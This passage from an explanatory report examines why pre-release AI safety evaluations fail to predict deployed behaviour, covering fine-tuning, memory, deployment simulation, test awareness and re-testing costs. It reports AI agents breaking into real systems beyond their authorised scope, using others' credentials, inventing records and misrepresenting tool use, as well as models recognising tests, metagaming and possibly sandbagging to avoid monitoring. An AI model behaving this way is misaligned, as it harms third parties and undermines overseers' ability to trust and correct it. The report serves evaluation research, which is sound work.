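The gains in software are small partly because testers already use generous limits there. The researchers also counted a run as a success if any of its submitted answers was right, and in half of the runs they told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Somebody breaking into a computer gets such feedback from whether the attack works, while somebody asking for advice on a laboratory procedure may not find out for weeks whether it was right.

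### New tools, permissions and users

A new tool can raise a model's capability in one narrow field. Davidson and colleagues mention a system that connected a language model to robotic hardware for synthesising chemicals. A test without that hardware would have missed what the combination could do.

New permissions mostly undermine behaviour results. A model that misreads an instruction in a chat window writes a bad answer, but with access to a company's mailbox or bank account it can send an email or move money by mistake. An agent also takes more steps, so it has more chances to go wrong. If a model oversteps its instructions once in 1,000 steps, and each step is independent, it will finish a 10-step task without incident 99% of the time but a 500-step task only about 61% of the time. Tools that read email or web pages also weaken safeguard results, because they give attackers new places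 to hide instructions.

New user groups can change both the rate of bad behaviour and how often safeguards fail. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to 10 in 100,000 messages from its present users and to 100 in 100,000 from teenagers. If teenagers go from almost none of the traffic to a fifth of it, the overall rate rises to 28 in 100,000 (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100), even though the model responds to each group as it did before. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol came from past ChatGPT conversations, so it is a better guide to ChatGPT than to a product with different users.

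### Customers who fine-tune the model

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, which customers use to teach a model about their own field. The provider's snapshot doesn't change, but the customer now has a different model. Fine-tuning can make a model more capable at narrow tasks. It can also undermine safeguard results, because it adjusts the same weights that make the model refuse harmful requests.

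A customer can weaken a model's safety by accident when fine-tuning it. In *SafeAnchor* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on a series of specialist subjects cut the safety score of Llama-2-7B-Chat by 47.8 points, from about 91. That is a small model from 2023, and today's largest models may lose less. The loss is partly avoidable, since the paper's own method kept 93% of the original safety score with little loss of performance in the new subjects. A customer would have to test the fine-tuned model to know how much safety it had lost.

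If the provider hosts the fine-tuned model, its outside filters can still catch some harmful requests. With open weights, the customer can leave out the filters, and anyone can deliberately remove the refusals. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compared models from only two families with and without their safeguards, and found that the difference in dangerous capability grew with model size. For an open model, a test without safeguards is therefore the better guide to what a determined user can do.

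### Long conversations and stored memory

Testers often start each trial with an empty conversation. An assistant that a company has used for six months may start each conversation with notes about the user, old instructions and summaries of earlier work. Its weights are the same as in the test, but it gets input that the testers never tried, which can change how it behaves, including what it refuses to do.

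*RADE* (2026), a proposal for controlling deployed assistants, points out that memory is useful because it preserves information over time, and can be dangerous for the same reason. A mistake or a planted instruction normally disappears with the conversation, but one saved in memory can return in every later session. Long conversations can instead lose information, because the software has to drop or summarise the oldest text when the conversation outgrows what the model can take in at once. That text may include the user's warning not to delete anything.

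### Weaknesses found after release

A safeguard result shows how a system withstood the methods its testers knew and had time to try. *Enmo Safety* (2026) cites the SafeEvalAgent evaluation, in which measured safety kept falling as the tests got harder. After release, attackers keep devising harder tests, and they have more people and no deadline. The 40-fold rise in expert effort that AISI reported applies to the first attacker to succeed, and anyone who copies the method may need only a few minutes. A provider can repair a model it hosts but not copies of open weights that people have already downloaded.

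Testers may also discover unwanted behaviour after release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. Customers who had relied on Sol's original card then had good reason to reconsider what the model should be allowed to access, even if its weights hadn't changed since launch.

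### Systems that learn while people use them

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) considers models that keep learning from their users after release. As such a model learns, its weights change, so the testers' report comes to describe a version that nobody uses any more.

The essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant that updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Over six months, it might learn about attack techniques from security researchers, which would undermine its capability results. It might learn that people who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate purpose, and refuse less often. It might also learn to recognise the formal style of safety tests and behave more cautiously in them than elsewhere. These changes could all happen without an attacker. Constant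 testing would not fully solve the problem, because the model could learn from the tests too.

One proposal is to limit how far a deployed model may drift from the tested version, and to retest it if it drifts further. Developers do not yet have a mature way to measure that drift. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning in deployment is "loss of certification", because benchmark reports and security reviews refer to particular weights. Its method lets a model learn without changing the released file. The reports would then still refer to the right file, but the model may behave differently after learning.

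*Position* (2026) argues that deployed reinforcement-learning systems should keep learning, and that a fixed system is no safer because the world changes around it, so it either gets worse or needs people to intervene. This is a fair objection to the Oxford essay's claim that an evaluation of a frozen model stays valid until the next update. But a tester can return to a frozen model after six months and try a new attack on the same weights. If the model has kept learning, the tester cannot tell whether a weakness found this way is new or was there from the start, unless somebody kept the old version.

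Most products on sale in late 2026 do not learn in this way. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers freeze a frontier model's weights when they deploy it, and that Claude's memories of a user are stored in a separate database. S&P Global (2026) also says that most deployed generative systems do not update their weights in use. In August, the e-commerce company Shopify said it collects corrections and failures from its own assistant because a frontier model does not learn from them by itself.

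Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, from September, predicts that routine weight updates will appear first in high-volume work with clear feedback. Before allowing these updates, teams would need protection against poisoned data and a way to undo bad updates. Some developers already use the term "continual learning" for a more conventional process. In *Thomson* (2026), it means training an existing model further and then evaluating the new version, including its safety.

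### Which results last, and how testers allow for the rest

Evidence that a model cannot do a task is more likely to go out of date than evidence that it can. Once a snapshot has completed a task, a better scaffold will not undo that result, so the evidence remains valid for as long as the snapshot exists. The danger may still shrink if defenders fix the flaw the model exploited.

Some failures persist even when a model gets more computing power. On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI thinks that extra computing power helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and does little when feedback is weak. The benefit also depends on the model. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a much larger token budget barely helped one model on Cybench, a hacking benchmark. The models in *Beyond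 Success Rate* (2026) did benefit from larger budgets on Cybench, but higher spending did not reliably lead to better results on a test of defensive work.

Testers can look for signs that a score would keep rising. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope at the end of a test as

(score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀(2),

which gives the gain in points for each tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 40% with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million, the slope is 3 / 0.301, or about 10 points. The researchers call anything below 1 point weak growth. In April, AISI found Claude Mythos Preview still improving at its limit of 100 million tokens. On The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer checkpoint levelled off before that limit, at a high but not perfect average. A flat curve is reassuring about larger budgets,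 but a different scaffold could still raise it.

Davidson and colleagues recommend testing with the best available techniques, treating the result as a lower bound and adding a "safety buffer", so that protections start before a model becomes dangerous. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and a warning threshold as met if it passed half of the tasks. Even this buffer may not be enough. AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens, which would fail under the 10% rule, might reach 30% at 50 million.

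METR leaves a margin by projecting its results forward. It estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from 2025, at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. It then extrapolated aggressively over the next six months to check whether the model's successors would reach a dangerous level, and judged the risk low. If horizons doubled every four months, for instance, they would multiply by 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, in six months. That would raise the central estimate to 7.6 hours and the upper one to 16.5 hours. METR warns that it cannot rule out a sudden break in the trend.

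A developer that hosts its model can use a smaller margin if it monitors how customers use the model and can block a dangerous new use. Once a developer releases the weights, it can no longer do this, so its margin has to cover whatever people later learn to do with them.

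## How well do pre-release tests predict behaviour after release?

Pre-release test results can also predict behaviour poorly on the day of release, before anyone has changed the system or found a new use for it. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by more than 100 experts and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. It adds that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than before.

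Checking a forecast means comparing the rate at which testers expected a behaviour with the rate at which it occurred after release. Most test results don't include an expected rate, because testers choose prompts that are difficult. For example, GPT-5.1 wrote hateful content in reply to 15.9% of the difficult prompts that OpenAI uses for that category, but in 0.038% of its replies to ChatGPT users after release. Both figures come from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI staff on forecasting how often behaviours occur after release.

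### Forecasting from earlier conversations

Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Draw random conversations that users recently had with the previous model, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of these replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. If 20 replies in 100,000 contain harassment, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.
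5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

OpenAI used this approach to make its harassment forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the simulation, the new model adds one reply to a conversation that somebody had with its predecessor, so the forecast leaves out how the user would have reacted to that reply. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

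The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The team used graders built on GPT-5 to look for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed content and forms of deception. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team left out business accounts, API traffic and conversations with file attachments, so the forecasts don't cover use by companies that buy API access.

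### How close the forecasts came

The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
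| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The forecast for this behaviour was too low by a factor of 21, and Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the current method.

Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easier to get when rates vary widely, and these ranged from about one to more than 300 cases per 100,000. A method that can tell common failures from rare ones can get a high correlation even if it misses many rates by a factor of two.

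The simulation was better than the difficult prompts at predicting whether a problem would grow or shrink. When the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16.

A developer could skip the simulation and assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate than this assumption on average. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed a lot, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates hardly changed. The reason to run the simulation is that a developer doesn't know in advance which behaviours will change, but for a model much like its predecessor, the old rates may be just as good a guide.

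OpenAI registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the launch. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the launch but before looking at the outcomes. During the analysis, it found two mistakes in the comparison figures, both of which had favoured its own method. The table gives the p-values at each stage, where a small value favours the simulation.

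| Forecasts | Against "no change" | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, before seeing outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Only the March forecasts were made before release, and they did not clearly beat either alternative. The final p-value of 0.047 is just under the usual 0.05 threshold, but the team made its corrections after seeing the outcomes and warns against treating the result as confirmatory. The evidence that simulation predicts behaviour better than difficult prompts do is therefore promising but rather thin.

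### Why the forecasts missed

A forecast can fail because users ask the new model different things, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the product accurately. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own conversations and compared them with its original replies, so any difference had to come from the simulation. To isolate the change in what users asked, they also compared GPT-5.4's behaviour in its own conversations with its behaviour in GPT-5.2's conversations.

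The biggest errors came from the simulation. A perfect copy of the product would have reduced the largest error from 21-fold to about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service, and they have since fixed it.

Some errors were consistently in the same direction. The GPT-5.4 forecast was too low for eight of the 11 kinds of disallowed content. The harassment forecasts were too low in all three launches, by factors of 1.8, 1.9 and 1.7. If this error persisted, OpenAI's forecast of 8.6 harassment cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol would mean about 15 in practice. The repaired software may have removed the error, so a reader of that card can't simply double the forecast, but it would be unwise to treat it as an upper limit.

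In a typical category, misbehaviour rates also varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next. OpenAI adjusted system prompts and other settings during these periods, so the variation cannot be attributed to users alone. Whatever the cause, a forecast that is accurate for the first weeks may be inaccurate a month later. Williams and colleagues think that basing forecasts on only the most recent conversations might help.

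### Rare harms and agents with tools

A simulation can only find failures that come up in the conversations it uses. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including one. The researchers suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for this when calculating the overall failure rate. If testers drew such conversations 100 times as often as they occur, for instance, each failure found there would count as a hundredth of a failure. This saves a lot of computing, but it doesn't help with new kinds of harm that a new tool makes possible, because nobody could have asked the old model for them.

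The method does limit how common a new type of misbehaviour could be, if it is a type the audit can detect. The team had about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations from after the launch and assumed that the audit would detect any new misbehaviour that appeared in them at least ten times. A problem with a true rate of 0.00286% would appear 20 times on average, and very rarely fewer than ten times. The audit found nothing new, so the researchers concluded that no new type was more common than that. This conclusion depends on the assumption that the audit misses nothing that appears ten or more times. The evidence for the audit's sensitivity is one earlier case, in which it would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out if anyone had run it then.

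Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files, websites and accounts outside the conversation. Testers can't easily rebuild all of these as they were, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm they want to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used another language model to simulate the tools. They gave this model the original record of the work, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, past examples of tool responses and read-only access to network services.

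One test of simulated sessions used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra help and 49.5% when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. That is a large improvement, though a judge from the same generation as the simulator may miss faults that a newer model would notice. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published after GPT-6.2 launched, still lists inconsistent tool responses as a way for models to recognise a simulation.

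### Can anyone else check?

OpenAI chose the behaviours, built the graders, held the data and judged its own forecasts. Registering the predictions gives some protection against bias, and the paper discloses mistakes that had made the method look better. But the same graders score both the simulation and the real conversations. If they miss a certain kind of harassment, the forecast and the outcome will agree even though both are too low.

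Outsiders can't repeat the study with OpenAI's data, but they can approximate it. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants agreed to publication. The average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, and the method picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside group could use this method to roughly compare chatbots from different companies. WildChat consists of old ChatGPT conversations and doesn't cover agents, so the group would have to show separately that the method works for other companies' models and for agents.

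### Models that recognise a test

Another advantage of testing with real conversations is that they rarely look like tests. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make the measured failure rate too low. Suppose a model recognises 80% of its trials as tests and behaves perfectly in them, but misbehaves in 5% of the rest. Testers will measure a failure rate of 1%, but the rate in real use, where the model seldom suspects a test, will be close to 5%. If its successor recognises 95% of the trials and is otherwise the same, the measured rate will fall to 0.25%. A system card would then report a fourfold improvement, even though the failure rate in real use would still be close to 5%.

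OpenAI measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. It showed a fresh copy of the model a complete transcript and asked whether the transcript came from a test. It searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it behaves as intended. It also looked for metagaming, the term Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) use in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* for reasoning about how someone grades or supervises the task.

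| Sign of awareness | Traditional tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh copy identifies a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

In the simulated deployments, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. GPT-5.2 detected traditional tests nearly perfectly, mostly from obvious clues such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. This is less alarming than the other rows, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about being tested while working. But the metagaming figures show that GPT-5.2 often did think about the grading unprompted, especially in alignment tests, where its behaviour matters most.

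Models can become more aware that they are being tested without anyone training them to. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo reported an experimental training run in which the share of tests where the model said it was being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI later found that metagaming increased in o3 and newer models during training to improve their capabilities, in games as well as in tests. A developer may therefore weaken its own safety tests by making the model more capable. Apollo's caution about GPT-6 Astra, which often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test, suggests that the problem persisted a year later.

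Anthropic expects the bias to make models look safer than they are, since a model may be more careful when it thinks somebody is watching. But the bias can also make models look less safe. When OpenAI compared tests with real use, models with a lot of metagaming respected warnings more often in production than in similar tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest this is partly because of what the model believes the test is for. For instance, a model might try to get round a warning it thinks is part of a puzzle, even if it would obey the same warning from a real administrator. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in production, so the test was a more reliable guide to how models ranked than to how often they respected warnings.

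Capability tests have a related problem called sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes a 2026 risk report in which Anthropic considers the possibility that a model might do this to improve its chances of release or avoid closer monitoring. Anthropic also thinks its models may recognise tests more often than its researchers can detect.

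Anthropic had a model look for sandbagging in 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests of Claude Opus 4.6. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objects that the check assumes a model hiding its abilities would sometimes admit it in its visible reasoning. That may be true of current models, but it is a weak assumption for later ones, particularly if developers train them in ways that make their reasoning harder to read.

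More realistic tests are the obvious remedy. Anthropic now bases some of its scenarios on real internal transcripts, and has resampled sessions from its coding product, Claude Code, to test for destructive actions. But more realistic tests can be less safe to run. After its models broke into real systems during evaluations in 2026, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many tests that give a model internet access. The pause was prudent, but it leaves less evidence about how the models behave when customers connect them to the internet.

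### One prompt or a whole conversation

Single-prompt tests cost little to run and are easy to repeat, but people usually get harmful help over several messages. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 13, 2026) points out that "safer than its predecessor" only means that a model scored better on tests somebody built. Anthropic defines a safety evaluation as a test of whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely and how severe that harm would be, which counting refusals does not measure.

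A model that refuses every question about suicide and self-harm would get a perfect refusal score but leave a person in crisis without help. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes Anthropic's view that declining to engage with such a person "is, itself, a failure". Anthropic recommends also measuring how often a model rejects harmless requests. It reports that in its own single-prompt tests on suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of clearly risky requests and refused 0.075% of harmless ones.

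Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 99.3% on the risky requests, and the older Claude Opus 4.1 scored 97.2%. All the models scored so close to the maximum that the test barely distinguishes them, and it doesn't measure how they respond when a user reveals more over time. Anthropic therefore adds tests with longer conversations. The newspaper Business Standard describes one of the company's examples, in which a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a financially secure partner for a widowed relative, through questions that may each look harmless.

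In these multi-turn tests, one AI model plays the user and responds to the tested model, which fails if any of its replies is inappropriate. This makes scores lower than on single-prompt tests even if the model is no worse in long conversations. A model that handles each message correctly 98.6% of the time, independently of the others, would get through five messages without a failure only 93% of the time. A lower conversation score is evidence of a weakness in long conversations only if the drop is larger than this.

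Two studies suggest that testing models with single prompts often misses a real weakness. AISI tested whether models could help with romance scams, impersonation of company bosses and identity theft. The models gave little practical help overall, but they gave more when testers split a request into harmless-looking questions. Cisco attacked 15 commercial models and succeeded between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time with a single prompt, depending on the model, and between 7.89% and 88.30% of the time over several turns. The ranking of the models also changed, so a buyer who chose the safest one from the single-prompt results might have chosen the wrong one. Cisco sells security products for AI and so has an interest in finding weaknesses, but it used the same models in both kinds of test.

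Simulated users can introduce errors into a test. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) uses WildChat conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed the user's opinion. Among the users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. A simulator based on a GPT model pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. It responded mainly to whether the assistant was right, which made little difference to real users. A test with this simulator could make a chatbot's mistakes look less harmful, because the simulator objects to errors that many people would not object to. Three other simulators reacted to a challenge much more like real users, so testers can reduce the problem by checking the simulator first.

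Tests with longer conversations also tend to have fewer items. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* suggests at least 1,000 different items for a simple single-prompt test and at least 100 for a complex test with several turns. By the rule of three, if a model passes 100 representative conversations without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. The guidance also warns against using tests of the API to draw conclusions about a consumer chatbot.

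### Days or weeks of access

Realistic conversations, expert grading and follow-up tests take time, and outside testers often have little of it. In July 2026, testers complained that developers gave them days with a new model when they needed weeks. Apollo and SecureBio then got only a few days each with GPT-6 Astra.

With so little time, a tester can run a prepared set of tests but can't do much to follow up a surprising result. If a model shows signs of recognising a test, somebody has to rewrite the scenario and run it again. Testers also have to check graders against human experts, and errors in the setup can take a while to find, as they did with Astra's health scores. A short test that finds a serious flaw is still useful, but if it finds nothing, the main reason may be the lack of time.

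Developers could also give testers access earlier, before a release deadline approaches. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic wants outside evaluators to understand its systems about as well as its own staff do, and says they should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. This arrangement could relieve the time pressure because the team can follow a model during development, but it depends on Anthropic's willingness to grant access.

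### What the tests have caught

Pre-release tests have stopped or delayed some releases. In April 2026, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* describes how Anthropic gave the model only to selected companies at first, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar tool. In September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

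Pre-release tests are hard to judge by what happens after release, because models that fail them never produce any data from real use. Nobody will know, for example, how often GPT-6.1 Astra would have overstepped its instructions if customers had used it. Studies such as OpenAI's cover only models that passed, so they may understate how useful the tests are for catching the worst models.

Tests can also identify a tendency without anyone foreseeing where it will cause trouble. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's break-ins partly to motivated reasoning in the company's models and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Tests had correctly identified both tendencies, which Anthropic had described in earlier system cards, but the company had not secured its test environments well enough for models that behave this way.

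OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a less encouraging case. During limited use by OpenAI's own staff, a model built for long-running tasks failed in new ways that the existing tests had not captured. As with the GPT-4o sycophancy update, nobody had written a test for the problem, but this time only employees had access. OpenAI paused their use of the model, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole tasks before restoring limited access. To find such problems earlier, OpenAI now also has AI agents search for situations in which a model misbehaves. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost data.

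A test that finds no problem is harder to interpret than one that finds a problem. Anthropic concluded with moderate confidence that Claude Mythos Preview probably had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. Redwood Research argues that such a conclusion requires evidence that the assessment would have found a dangerous tendency if there had been one, and that neither capability tests nor auditing games provide strong evidence of this. In an auditing game, testers search for a flaw that colleagues have planted in a model, which may be easier to find than one that develops during training and that the model has reason to hide.

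In a discussion of the Claude 4 system card, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that if a developer runs the same tests on many snapshots of a model, adjusts the training until a snapshot passes most of them and then releases that snapshot, the procedure guarantees the pass. The model may have improved in general, or only in situations that resemble the tests. A developer could tell the difference by keeping some tests out of every training decision and running them once, on the final snapshot.

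## What speaks for and against continuous re-testing?

Many researchers want developers to keep checking a system after release, because a pre-release result can be wrong from the start or go out of date. Developers could repeat tests on a schedule, repeat them after every change, or monitor real use, and each method can find faults that the others miss.

### Schedules, changes and monitoring

Suppose an engineer edits a provider's filters and accidentally stops them from blocking questions about weapons. If the provider tests every change before customers get it, including edits to filters, it can catch the mistake before anyone is harmed. It will also know the cause, since nothing else has changed. But this works only if the tester knows there is a change to test. Customers usually don't know, and sometimes the provider doesn't either, as when infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers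 for weeks in 2025.

A scheduled test does not depend on anyone noticing the edit. If it runs weekly, it will find a fault an average of 3.5 days after the fault appears, assuming the next run detects it. It can also show that an unchanged system has become easier to attack, but only if the testers keep adding new attacks.

Monitoring would catch the mistake only after a user had asked about weapons, received an answer and set off an alarm, which is too late to stop the first few answers. But only monitoring shows how often real users run into a problem, and it can find problems nobody has written a test for. It cannot reveal a dangerous ability that no user has tried to exploit, and a developer cannot monitor open weights on other people's computers.

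A fault found in past records can also become a new test. After Claude models broke into real systems during evaluations, Anthropic recreated part of one incident in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5, the model in that incident, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in roughly 30%. Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed a problem this severe, so repeating them every month would probably have missed it too.

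### Who argues for re-testing

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues for audits throughout a system's life, because tests on prepared data cannot show how people will respond to the system or what new uses they will find for it. It proposes that auditors turn each safety requirement into a measurable limit, then keep estimating the risk that the system exceeds it.

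Agreeing on the limit can be the hardest part. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a tool used in US criminal justice to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that its false alarms fell disproportionately on Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool was fair by another standard, under which a given score means the same risk for every group. Both sides relied on the same data, so more frequent tests would not have settled the dispute. Vadlamani and colleagues think AI safety has a similar problem, since much of the research still assumes that people will recognise unsafe behaviour when they see it.

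Abraham and Bucknall argue more narrowly that providers should have to disclose some changes or evaluate the system again after making them, because regulators, researchers and customers use published evaluations as evidence about the current system. They also propose legal protection for outsiders who run benchmarks in the public interest, because providers' terms of service can discourage such work.

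### What an evaluation costs

Testing with short text prompts costs very little. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) reports an experiment that sent 16,564 requests to eight models for $5.35. Larger models and longer tasks cost far more. At April 2025 prices, *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimated that one run of Cybench, a hacking benchmark, would cost $1.57 with DeepSeek-R1 and $197 with GPT-4.5. On the hardest level of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, the estimates for the same two models were $9.37 and $1,265.

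Agents are expensive to test because each attempt takes many steps. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) compiles costs from several agent benchmarks.

| Evaluation | Task | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA, one agent | Answer questions with the help of tools | $8 to $2,800 |
| MLE-Bench, one agent | Enter 75 machine-learning competitions | $5,500, including 1,800 hours on a graphics processor |
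| PaperBench, one agent | Reproduce 20 research papers | $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine benchmarks with nine models | $40,000 |
| The same leaderboard, eight runs of each | As above | $320,000 |

Repeated runs matter because a single run can overstate an agent's reliability. In one case Hugging Face cites, performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed in all eight runs.

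These figures leave out the work of designing the tests and reading the transcripts, and evaluators seldom publish how many hours that takes. As a rough indication, the human baseline for RE-Bench, METR's test of research engineering, took 71 attempts by experts at up to eight hours each, or at most 568 hours. METR could then reuse the baseline, so repeating a test should take less staff time than building one.

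*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates that thorough testing of new capabilities may cost millions of dollars a year. It argues that the money is well spent because each capability soon becomes cheap enough for many more people to use. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that benchmarking costs had stayed level or risen overall despite falling prices, probably because evaluators had moved on to larger models that reason at greater length. The FAR.AI argument is a good reason to pay for an expensive test when a capability first appears, but a weaker reason to repeat the test every week.

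Evaluators could also save money by sharing full records of their runs, as Hugging Face recommends. This works best when everyone tests the same fixed snapshot.

### How many prompts it takes to notice a change

Evaluators can cut the computation for some question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order, but for agent benchmarks the cut is only a factor of 2 to 3.5. Ranking models is also easier than detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%. With 100 prompts, that rise means two expected failures instead of one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

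To choose a sample size, a tester first decides how often the comparison may be wrong. A common choice is a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and an 80% chance of detecting a real change of a given size, known as the test's power. If the failure rate goes from p₁ to p₂, the number of prompts needed for each version is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

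where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% and 0.84 to the 80%. For a rise from 1% to 2%, this is 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 prompts. The tester would then expect about 23 failures from the old version and 46 from the new one.

A developer that tracks 50 such measures needs 115,000 prompts for each version. These would cost roughly $145 at the price *The Paradox of Robustness* paid for Claude Haiku 4.5, about an eighth of a cent per request. If every prompt were an agent task at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average cost of $1.84, the total would be about $212,000. Running those agent tasks every week for the current version alone would cost $11 million a year.

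False alarms add to the work. Even if none of the 50 measures has changed, an average of 5% will raise an alarm each week, which is 2.5 false alarms a week or 130 a year. If the measures are independent, the chance of a week without any false alarm is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Measures that overlap raise alarms in clusters, so more weeks will have no false alarms, but the average stays the same.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each measure then has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and the developer gets about one every 20 weeks across all measures. But the 1.96 in the formula becomes 3.29, so a test with 2,300 prompts has only a 31% chance of detecting the rise from 1% to 2%. Restoring the chance to 80% takes about 5,000 prompts per version. If the developer keeps to 2,300 and draws fresh samples every week, the average delay in detecting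 the rise grows from about 5 days to about 19.

It is often better to respond to a first alarm by testing again. If the tester repeats each flagged comparison with twice as many prompts, all of them new, two false alarms in a row on the same measure will occur about once every eight weeks, and the chance of detecting the real rise stays at about 78%. In a week without changes, the second round adds only about a tenth to the number of prompts. But it needs new answers from both versions, so the old version must still be available. If the tester keeps reusing the old version's original answers, and those happened to contain unusually few failures, the same false alarm can return week after week.

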